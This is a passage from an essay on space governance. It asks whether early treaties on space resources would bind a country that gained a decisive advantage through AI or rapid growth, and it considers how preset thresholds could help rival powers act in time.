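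The strongest reply to MacAskill is that whoever already dominated Earth could ignore the rules. If AI or rapid growth on Earth had given one country a decisive strategic advantage, nobody could punish it for breaking a treaty. Carson Ezell, who researches space governance, concedes that specific regulations written before human-level AI might not matter much, but expects parts of the framework to survive. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* adds that powerful countries and companies lead the negotiations and mostly follow their existing interests, so outsiders will usually struggle to influence them.

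This limits the value of early rules, but they could still matter if several powers remained close to equal. Rivals would then have the strength to stop one country from taking everything, and might fail only because they couldn't agree on when an ordinary mining business had become a threat. If they had set a threshold in advance, they would know when to act.

The leading country might want such rules itself, since the smaller country could take most of space by starting first. The United States has less reason to worry about that while its rivals have no cheap heavy rocket. It might want limits more once China could launch as cheaply, but by then each side might have equipment on the Moon that it didn't want to give up.
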